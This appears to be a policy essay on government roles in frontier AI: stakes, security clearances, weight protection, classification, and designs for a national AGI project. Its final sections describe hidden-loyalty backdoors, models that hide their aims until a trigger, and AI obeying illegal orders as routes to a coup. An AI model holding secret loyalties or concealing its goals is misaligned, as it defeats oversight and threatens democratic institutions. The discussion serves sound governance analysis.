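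Some evidence suggests that governments are lenient with what they own. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to pay a penalty. Many of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which face different pressures from a listed company, so the finding supports the objection to full public ownership more than the objection to a 5 percent stake.

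A state with seats on the board would also learn things that a regulator doesn't. Its directors could ask about a test of hacking agents before it began, whereas a regulator would receive an incident report only after the damage. However, the kinds of ownership that give the state this advantage also create the worst conflict.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) tries to remove the conflict by making the state a passive owner. A separate public fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates or buys AI could run it. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any board members would have a narrow financial mandate. The company would get no special treatment in procurement and no protection from competition law, liability or bankruptcy.

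These rules would stop an official from using shares to give orders, but a president who appoints the regulators could still want the fund to do well. Kalash himself warns that a company may offer a stake as "political insurance", because a few percent of its equity could cost less than strict regulation. OpenAI made its reported offer while Washington was holding up new models, which makes the warning hard to dismiss. With only a passive stake, security officials would also still need a license, a contract or an emergency power to affect the release of the network-attacking model.

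### Whether foreign customers would stay

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted in June that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. He compared this to American distrust of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Intel gave its investors a similar warning in August 2025, saying that the government's stake could harm its business abroad, which had brought in 76 percent of its revenue the year before.

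Huawei is an awkward comparison, however. It says its employees own it, and American officials distrust it largely because Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. Foreign customers of American developers have a similar worry, whoever holds the shares. The American government owned no part of Anthropic when it sent the letter that cut off Fable 5 for users around the world. Before Trump raised the idea of a public stake, Simon Koser, who co-founded an AI startup, already expected European companies and governments to feel more comfortable with a domestic supplier such as France's Mistral. He cited AI's growing role in national security.

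State shareholders don't always deter foreign buyers. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, and American airlines buy its planes. But an AI model may handle a customer's contracts, medical records and source code, so buyers would want to know whether officials could see that data or secretly change the model. A passive 5 percent stake gives officials no way to do either, while directors who answer to a government commission could at least ask the company to allow either. A hospital would have good reason to distinguish between these two arrangements, though its managers may never read the terms of the shares.

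## Security clearances, classification and protected sites

A government can have a lot of control over a company without owning any of it. American defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin have ordinary shareholders, but officials inspect their buildings, decide which employees may see secret work, and can keep a foreign owner off the board. The companies accept this because classified work requires a *facility clearance*, which is official permission for a company site to hold information that the government has formally made secret.

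### How a company gets cleared

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for company security clearances. A company can't apply for a clearance itself. It must need classified information for its work, and a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. It must also be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct.

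Vetting starts with three people whom the company names: a senior manager who answers for the site, a security officer, and an official who watches for staff who might leak or steal. With rare exceptions all three must be US citizens, and the government investigates each of them. Other directors and executives with influence over the company must either pass the same vetting or accept formal exclusion, in which the board resolves that they will not see the classified information and can't affect the classified work. Excluded directors still share responsibility for the whole business, although they can't see everything that directors of an ordinary company normally could.

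Other employees need a favorable government decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. The investigation for a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. Foreign nationals can't get an ordinary clearance. An agency that urgently needs a rare skill can grant a foreign national limited access, but never to Top Secret or intelligence information. These limits also apply to permanent residents, even though they are exempt from the export rule on foreign staff.

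Officials must approve any computer system that handles classified material, and in practice these systems run on networks separate from the company's ordinary ones. Government inspectors visit regularly, sometimes without notice, and may examine any area or container under the company's control. The company must report lost secrets, suspicious approaches to its staff, changes of ownership and unfavorable information about its cleared employees. If it fails to meet these requirements, it can lose the right to bid on new classified work and eventually its clearance.

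These arrangements protect the government's secrets. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance during its dispute with the Pentagon and still employed foreign researchers and sold Claude to the public. A developer can put its classified work in a small cleared group or a subsidiary and run everything else as before. The arrangements would change the whole company only if its models or research became classified.

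### When the owners are foreign

A company with foreign owners has to limit those owners' influence before it can get a clearance. *Mitigation Agreements*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles most clearances, describes measures that get stricter as a foreign owner's power over the company grows.

If a British investor holds 10 percent of a contractor's votes, too few to appoint a director, a *board resolution* may be enough. In it, the directors name the investor and certify that he will not get classified information. If a Danish company holds 25 percent and can appoint a director, the contractor may need a *security control agreement*. Under this agreement, at least one American outsider with a security clearance joins the board, and a permanent committee of cleared directors oversees the classified work.

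An owner with effective control may get a *special security agreement*, which lets it keep a minority of board seats and a voice in the business. Before the company can receive Top Secret or other especially sensitive information, the government may also have to find that sharing it serves the national interest. Contractors disliked this requirement, and when ISOO, the federal office that oversees the clearance program, revised its rules in 2018, most of the comments it received were about these findings. Commenters strongly recommended abolishing them.

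The strictest measures shut the foreign owner out of nearly all decisions. Under a *proxy agreement*, three cleared American citizens with no earlier connection to the company or its owner take over the owner's votes, join the board and elect the other directors. They run the business as they see fit, and need the owner's consent only to sell a substantial part of the company, pledge its stock or assets, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. A *voting trust* works the same way, but the three citizens also hold legal title to the shares. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security*, a 1996 report by Congress's audit office, shows that majority foreign-owned contractors already had to accept one of three agreements, including these two, before they could get a clearance.

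A proxy agreement removes shareholders' usual power to vote out directors, even from an owner with every share. The owner's emails and calls to the company must follow a government-approved plan, but it still benefits from the profits.

These rules would probably place little burden on today's developers. SoftBank, a Japanese company, held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and a stake of that size without a board seat might require only a board resolution. But the proxy board shows how completely a law can separate owners' profits from control of the company. If Congress came to see a developer's American shareholders as the danger, it could write a similar law for them without having to buy the company.

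### Five levels of protection for model weights

Stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying a model takes more than security clearances. The usual reference on how to do it is RAND (2024), a study by a nonprofit research organization. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels (SL), each of which includes the measures from the levels below it.

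| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying |
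| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. If they take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief who had taken over the machine would need about 23 days to copy them, and the security team might notice. The same limit allows roughly 170,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research group but might be too little for a popular product. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical.

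At SL5, staff could reach the weights only under supervision, and guards would routinely inspect devices. Hardware and software would have to come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. Nobody could connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. But a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, so RAND exempted production use from full isolation and called for new hardware to protect it. In mid-2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community.

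The experts agreed about the lowest security levels but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously slow the most capable states. An official who ordered a developer to meet SL5 would therefore impose large, certain burdens for a benefit that the experts dispute.

Weights are also easier to protect than the methods that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to these methods. A researcher can give one away in a short conversation or a few lines of code, so the main defense is to divide the work and let each person know only part of it. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights,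 because the thief still has to train a model.

### How far developers have got

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected them to do this less often. Keeping weights on a laptop would not meet the requirements of SL2.

The leading companies have tightened their security since 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its most capable model, with more than 100 security controls. It was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but expressly did not cover sophisticated state programs or highly capable insiders. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers, added fingerprint checks and restricted which staff could discuss sensitive projects. Google DeepMind's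 2025 safety framework recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, and warned that one company's precautions would achieve little if others didn't match them.

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment on SL5 as an example of why companies cannot achieve some safeguards alone. A year earlier, it had asked the government for faster clearances for industry staff and for classified channels through which intelligence agencies could warn developers of attacks. Security is one of the few areas in which developers have asked for more state involvement. One condition of this help is that staff need clearances to receive secret warnings.

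The government has mostly written plans and standards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work. Under the defense law Trump signed that December, the Pentagon must develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys. Like other contract terms, these requirements may not cover the developer's own copy of a model. No frontier developer seems to have publicly claimed to have reached SL5.

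### Who may make something secret

Only an official with written authority can classify information for the first time. Contractors' employees can't do this, but under the Department of Defense manual they must mark any document in which they repeat or paraphrase information that is already classified. A training plan, a set of slides and an email can therefore all become classified because they repeat one classified test result.

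The executive order behind this system, issued in 2009, covers information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it. It also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. The order mostly doesn't cover research that a developer pays for itself. Officials couldn't simply classify the company's network-attacking model, but they could classify their own tests of it or a version built under a secret contract.

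Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, information about their design and manufacture is "restricted data" from the moment it exists until the government releases it, no matter who produced it. Lawyers call this *born secret*. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone would hold restricted data even if no official knew about it.

In 1979 the government invoked this rule against The Progressive, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and no secret documents, and had pieced the design together from published sources, plant tours and interviews. In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He accepted that the order restricted free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could help bring about a nuclear war.

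The order lasted about six months. During that time, a public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory turned out to have kept reports with similar information on its open shelves. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information from Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied bomb design as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to use the born-secret rule to silence people who have worked out the information themselves.

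### A born-secret law for AI

To treat AI research this way, Congress would have to pass a new statute that defines what becomes secret, names the body that can release it, and sets out how companies may keep using it. The last provision has a precedent in nuclear law, which lets private firms apply for permits to see certain restricted data.

A legal definition of classified AI knowledge would be much harder to write than one for nuclear weapons. Few people outside weapons work need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but a training method that helps a model find security flaws may also help it write ordinary software. A law covering every method that greatly improves frontier models would apply to work at universities and chip companies. Much of the knowledge is already public, and the law wouldn't bind researchers in other countries.

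Cryptography is a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. When university mathematicians began publishing on codes in the 1970s, the NSA feared that their work would help its targets. Its director sought controls, and in the early 1980s the two sides agreed on voluntary review of papers. Open research continued and produced encryption that now protects online banking. A born-secret rule might have made some codes easier for the NSA to break, but it might also have made online payments less secure.

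A law limited to weights looks more workable. Weights are a distinct file, and officials could test whether the model crosses a stated threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk. The law could restrict copying and storage while still letting customers use the model. If the law treated use as disclosure, as the Fable 5 letter did, the developer of the network-attacking model couldn't sell access until an official released it from secrecy. The law would then in effect require a license to release the model, on grounds the public could not read.

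A ban on publishing research papers would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Courts would probably accept a requirement to guard files more readily than restrictions on discussing ideas.

### What secrecy would cost

The most serious drawback of requiring clearances would probably be the loss of researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. Some people with foreign first degrees were already American citizens, and many others have since become citizens. But in a laboratory of 400 researchers with this mix, about 250 would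 have first degrees from abroad. If half of those were now citizens, about 125 would still be ineligible for an ordinary clearance.

Most such researchers want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, reported in late 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so. A rule that removed them from frontier work could lead some of them to join Chinese competitors and take what they had learned with them.

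Insider theft is a real risk. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and systems. Vetting might have caught him, but it did not catch Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty, since several of the most damaging spies against the United States were born there.

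Classification would also restrict outside testing. Britain's AI Security Institute would need American permission to test a classified model, and university researchers would mostly have to work on older or weaker models. For models used only inside a company, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests telling cleared staff and relevant agencies about the models' abilities and safeguards before internal use begins. Officials would then learn earlier than they do now about a danger like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but other companies running the same kind of test might learn nothing from it.

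An employee who sees a danger would have fewer places to report it, and one who gives classified information to a reporter may go to prison. Intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general (an internal watchdog), who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to Congress. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If an employee warned that a model wasn't safe enough, a manager could easily call that a policy disagreement.

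In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a better way for technical staff in a government-run project to raise complaints. Leaders would have to resolve complaints as well as receive them, and a representative could speak for an employee to keep the employee's name secret. Current law requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show for a risk that hasn't yet appeared, so she also suggests protecting people who disclose information in the reasonable belief that this would make a catastrophe less likely.

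### Why some would pay the price

Supporters of strict security reply that a lead is worth nothing if a rival can copy the model. Suppose the developer of the network-attacking model is nine months ahead and plans to spend that time helping vetted defenders fix the flaws it finds. If the rival state steals the weights in the first week, it can start looking for the same flaws immediately, without the filters that restrict ordinary customers. The developer may also decide that it no longer has time to be careful.

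Running a model from stolen weights costs far less than training one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). It also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. A thief can pass the weights on to others, so the danger may spread well beyond the state that first stole them.

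This is a convincing argument for guarding the weights of a few dangerous models, at least for the months before other developers catch up, but not for making the whole field secret. Foreign researchers could still train and study a model through software that doesn't let them copy it, which is what SL3 is meant to provide. RAND suggests such interfaces as a way to protect weights without cutting off so many staff. A company that protected its weights well could leave most of its research open, though some of its methods would leak.

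### Who watches a secret program

When a program is secret, a few people have to check it on the public's behalf. The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Congress can also cut off a program's money. The armed services committees do similar work for military programs, but officials may limit briefings on some of the most secret Pentagon programs to the leaders of the defense committees. Inspectors general can demand documents and interview staff inside their own agencies.

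This system has missed or tolerated serious abuses. The CIA began its harsh interrogation program in 2002 but didn't brief the full intelligence committees until September 2006, just before President Bush revealed it to the public. The Senate intelligence committee reviewed millions of pages of records and concluded in 2014 that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The agency disputed parts of that report. Its own inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the Senate investigators' computer files.

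Overseers may also be unable to act on what they know. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about the program.

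Inspectors general depend on officials they are supposed to check. In 2019 the intelligence inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress for about three weeks past the deadline. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not notifying Congress properly, but did not reinstate them.

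In a secret AI program, members of Congress would also have to judge whether a model was safe to train further, with very few cleared advisers who could assess the quality of the tests. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes specialist auditors alongside the usual government oversight, and a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom to act. The board could block a training run before it began, whereas a committee that controls the budget usually acts months later. But the board's members would need protection from dismissal, which the courts may no longer enforce.

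## A single national project to build advanced AI

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her board for a *national project*, a state-directed program that brings a country's most advanced AI development to one place or under one command. The country's other developers must join the program or stop building frontier models; otherwise, the state is just another competitor. A national project doesn't require nationalization, since a government could put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under one command and leave their shareholders in place. Nor would buying OpenAI create a national project if Anthropic and Google continued to compete with it.

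Congress could stop the other developers by banning large training runs outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a disputed shortcut, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else can complete a frontier training run. The government might also owe the owners compensation.

Most proposed national projects aim to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

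### Three ways to organize it

A *secret military program* would be modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The US Army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, and the government owned the plants, but private organizations operated them. DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. Groves divided the work so that most of the roughly 125,000 workers didn't know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In an AI version, the state would own the data centers and model weights and pay companies to run them.

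When General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, there was no commercial atomic energy industry to shut down, and many of the scientists he needed worked at universities. Today's frontier AI developers have customers around the world, and one of them, Google DeepMind, is based in London. A US president who ordered these companies to join a national project would have to decide what to do about products such as ChatGPT and the people who rely on them.

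A *civilian agency working through contractors* would follow the model of Apollo, the program that put Americans on the Moon in 1969. NASA set the requirements and checked the results, while companies such as Boeing and Grumman built the rockets and spacecraft. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak, most of them for contractors, and the public could follow its progress and budget.

Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer this model in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military effort would make people distrust AI, much as the atomic bomb made them distrust nuclear power. They also think a country gains more by using AI widely than by inventing it first. The program they propose would fund safety research, energy supply,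 public education and technical approaches that companies neglect.

Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Some private plans are larger. Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to spend $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. A public program on Apollo's scale might therefore not lead the field unless the companies joined it. Chessen and Martell don't propose requiring them to join, so their program would not be a national project in the strict sense.

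A *partnership of companies under state direction* would borrow from Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 the health department and the Pentagon backed several competing vaccine makers because they couldn't tell which would succeed. They paid for trials and factories and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The companies kept their patents and continued to compete, and regulators authorized the first vaccine about seven months after the program began. An AI partnership could copy the contracts and the help with supplies, but merging the developers would remove the protection that backing competitors gave against choosing the wrong method.

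The project's design would affect who could use the network-attacking model. A military program might keep it for spies, soldiers and a few defenders of critical systems. A civilian agency could offer it more widely to hospitals and power companies so they could find their own security flaws. The companies in a partnership would presumably push to sell a restricted version.

### What happened to nuclear technology after the war

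Supporters of a national project often expect civilian AI to return to private companies once the most dangerous period has passed. Nuclear history partly supports this expectation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave the state a monopoly. The commission owned the nuclear fuel and the plants that made it, and companies could work only as its contractors.

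In 1954 Congress let companies build and own nuclear reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission, although they could not own the fuel until 1964. The commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and critics accused it of playing down reactor hazards. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

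The US government's monopoly on nuclear reactors lasted eight years, and a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power for another twenty. An AI project would have the same conflict of interest from its first day if its leaders both built the models and judged whether they were safe. Congress could avoid this by creating a separate regulator at the start.

Returning AI to private companies might also be harder than it was with nuclear technology. Ordinary reactor fuel isn't enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors can measure enrichment. But the same AI model may be able to both repair networks and attack them, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector at a data center would find no physical trace of what the chips had computed. Officials would have less evidence for deciding which parts of the technology were safe to release, and might keep all of it.

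### "The Project"

The best-known forecast of a national project is "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that Washington would start debating a Manhattan Project for AGI around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of it would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

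Aschenbrenner thinks a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government is more likely than the military employing the researchers directly, though he doesn't rule that out. The venture's ties to the Pentagon would resemble those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the 1940s, when most of Congress knew nothing about the atomic bomb. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in how people saw the technology's prospects.

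By December 2026 his forecast had come only partly true. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. The summer's break-ins were a milder version of this, and the government became much more involved. But it responded with a voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force, which commands no developer. The companies have also become harder to merge, since Anthropic's directors would now have to justify a merger to public shareholders.

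His deadline is still two years away, and he argues that governments often do little until they suddenly do a great deal. In March 2020, American officials went from playing down COVID-19 to shutting down much of the country within weeks. A slow response so far is therefore weak evidence against him. A bigger problem is that his forecast of a project "in one form or another" is vague. It has nearly come true if ordinary defense contracts count, but there has been little progress toward a merger under state command.

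### What Washington has proposed

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The plan looks more like Operation Warp Speed than the Manhattan Project, because it did not ask Congress to merge those companies or stop any of them. Congress does not seem to have acted on the recommendation.

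President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data, train models on that data, and use AI agents to speed up experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

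The Genesis Mission is not a national project in the sense used here, because none of those companies stopped its own frontier work or handed over control of it. The mission is meant for scientific discovery, and the companies still decide how to build general-purpose models. But it could make a national project easier to start. It brings companies onto secure government computers and requires officials to settle who owns the results and who may use the system. A later president could build on those arrangements.

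### Sharing the project with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training together with private companies. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The partners would agree on a pilot, invest more if it went well, bring in the remaining projects, and then negotiate with adversaries. The joint effort would become a single project only when the others joined. Belfield thinks it would be less likely to provoke other countries than a project run by one government or a few technology companies, and that they would trust it more.

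To enforce his plan, Belfield would bar countries that don't regulate frontier AI properly from importing the best chips. The plan assumes that leading models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and says a run 10,000 times larger may be possible by 2030. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run would need about 58 million chips for 100 days, a purchase officials would be unlikely to miss. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less effective if developers found ways to train with far less computing or to spread a run across many small sites.

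An ally would also want to know whether its rights would last. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. A country joining another's AI project would be wise to insist on a ratified treaty and to keep some of the chips on its own soil.

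*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines what rules might govern a joint project between governments, though Forethought calls most of the series work in progress. A Forethought podcast about the series discusses a model based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that several governments founded in 1964. Intelsat treated satellites as commercial infrastructure, and its American member began with about 61 percent of the votes. A similar arrangement might persuade the United States to join an AGI project, but with a majority of the votes it could still decide most questions alone.

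### The case for a single project

Supporters argue that a single project would stop companies from racing each other. Suppose two developers have each finished a model that can attack networks. One wants to wait three months while defenders fix the flaws its model has found, but the other could release its model next week and win the customers. With one project, nobody could take advantage of the delay. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one standard for stopping work without the risk that a less careful company would ignore it.

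The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They point out that a law binding both developers would also let the careful one wait, and that teams inside a single project might still race each other. Competition can also improve safety. Companies examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. The point about customers is less convincing for the network-attacking model, because the people it harms may not be its customers.

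Regulation looks less dependable as an alternative to a national project after a year in which Congress passed none of the main frontier AI bills. But Congress also seems unlikely to agree on merging the industry when it can't agree on incident reports. A national project could also reduce racing among domestic developers but lead a rival state to speed up, which would cancel some or all of the gain.

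Supporters also say a single project could protect its model weights better than separate companies could. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money to secure each one, and closer help from the intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner considers security reason enough for a government project, because he thinks a private company probably can't withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its weights.

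Whether a single project would make theft less likely depends on which thefts matter. If three developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. A single project with a 20 percent chance would therefore be an improvement for anyone worried about weights spreading to terrorists or small states. But a rival state may want only the best model, and the project would double its chance of stealing that model's weights, from 10 to 20 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but Hadshar and Davidson similarly think centralization is more likely to slow the spread of dangerous models than to stop China from stealing one.

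They also doubt that good security requires merging the companies into one project. A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large one would have many people and buildings to guard. Officials could instead require strong security at several companies and help them achieve it. The Manhattan Project shows the risk of relying on secrecy. Spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union so much information that its first bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of an American design.

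Another argument for a national project is that advanced AI should be under public authority. Aschenbrenner objects to letting one chief executive command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He notes that OpenAI's special governance structure failed its first real test, the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. The constitution, the courts and an army that obeys the law have restrained American presidents for much longer. The United States also controls its nuclear weapons through one chain of command, and nobody proposes dividing them among several companies to make them safer.

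That is a good argument for public authority over the most dangerous models, but a licensing law could provide that authority without a merger. The comparison with the army has a more serious weakness. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the restraints on a government, and a project that replaced soldiers and officials with AI could remove that protection.

Some people consider the debate pointless because they think a single project is inevitable, among other reasons because of the rising cost of training. Hadshar and Davidson answer that rising costs could leave a few developers rather than just one. If a model cost $100 billion to train and the market brought in $250 billion, two developers could split the sales and each still cover its costs. Competition law also discourages mergers into a monopoly.

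Another reason for a single project is that a company whose AI improves itself might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously but think governments could limit the lead by making the company sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. National security may also give the government a reason to get involved, but it can do so through defense contracts and partnerships while leaving several developers in place.

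Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They say they could easily be wrong, and list what would change their minds, including evidence that the government can secure one project but not several. They put the chance of disaster from AI that escapes its makers' control below 10 percent. Someone who thought it was 50 percent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a single project that could stop development. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, one project or several, matters more than the number of projects.

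### How a project could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond what existed when the paper was written. It makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

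Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and enough workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, and soldiers have often refused to join coups. AI could remove this limit if it replaced these people and obeyed only the person at the top. This could happen without a conspiracy. For instance, a military might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, then discover during a crisis that the robots follow an illegal order.

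The loyalty could also be hidden. A project leader could tell AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the armed forces might depend on AI systems that had passed every test but were secretly loyal to him. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a certain signal appears. Davidson and colleagues described the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover, and thought planting a reliable hidden loyalty would still take a lot of technical work. They expect this to become easier once AI does most of the research and few humans look at the code.

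A leader with sole access to the best models might not even need AI in the army to seize power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run 1 million to 10 billion copies of an AI that used computing as efficiently as a human brain. They divide the computing the company might own, about 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of what a brain does, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would equal about 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end would be a large staff for one politician. Such a staff could plan a campaign, find gaps in the constitution, or break into military systems, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

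A single national project would make hidden loyalties in its AI models harder to detect. Nobody outside the project would understand the models well enough to check them, and the government couldn't use one developer's AI to monitor another's. Every agency would also depend on the same supplier, so one hidden loyalty could affect all of them. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models with the public.

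Aschenbrenner uses the same fear of a coup to argue for a national project, because he thinks the head of a private company could overthrow the government if AI did the employees' work. Davidson and colleagues agree that company executives could be dangerous even when several companies compete, but they think rivals with similar models would restrain one another.

This restraint would last only as long as the models stayed similar. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If one company's AI took over its research four months before its competitors' did, those competitors could become unable to check it. Keeping several developers would then protect the public much less, unless the government limited the leader's advantage.

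### Safeguards inside the project

Davidson and colleagues advise governments against creating a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If a government does create one, they recommend a partnership with companies over full nationalization, with several firms allowed to adapt and sell the project's models. They also recommend that Congress, the courts and ideally allied governments oversee it. Congress could approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders, and the most serious decisions could require the consent of several officials.

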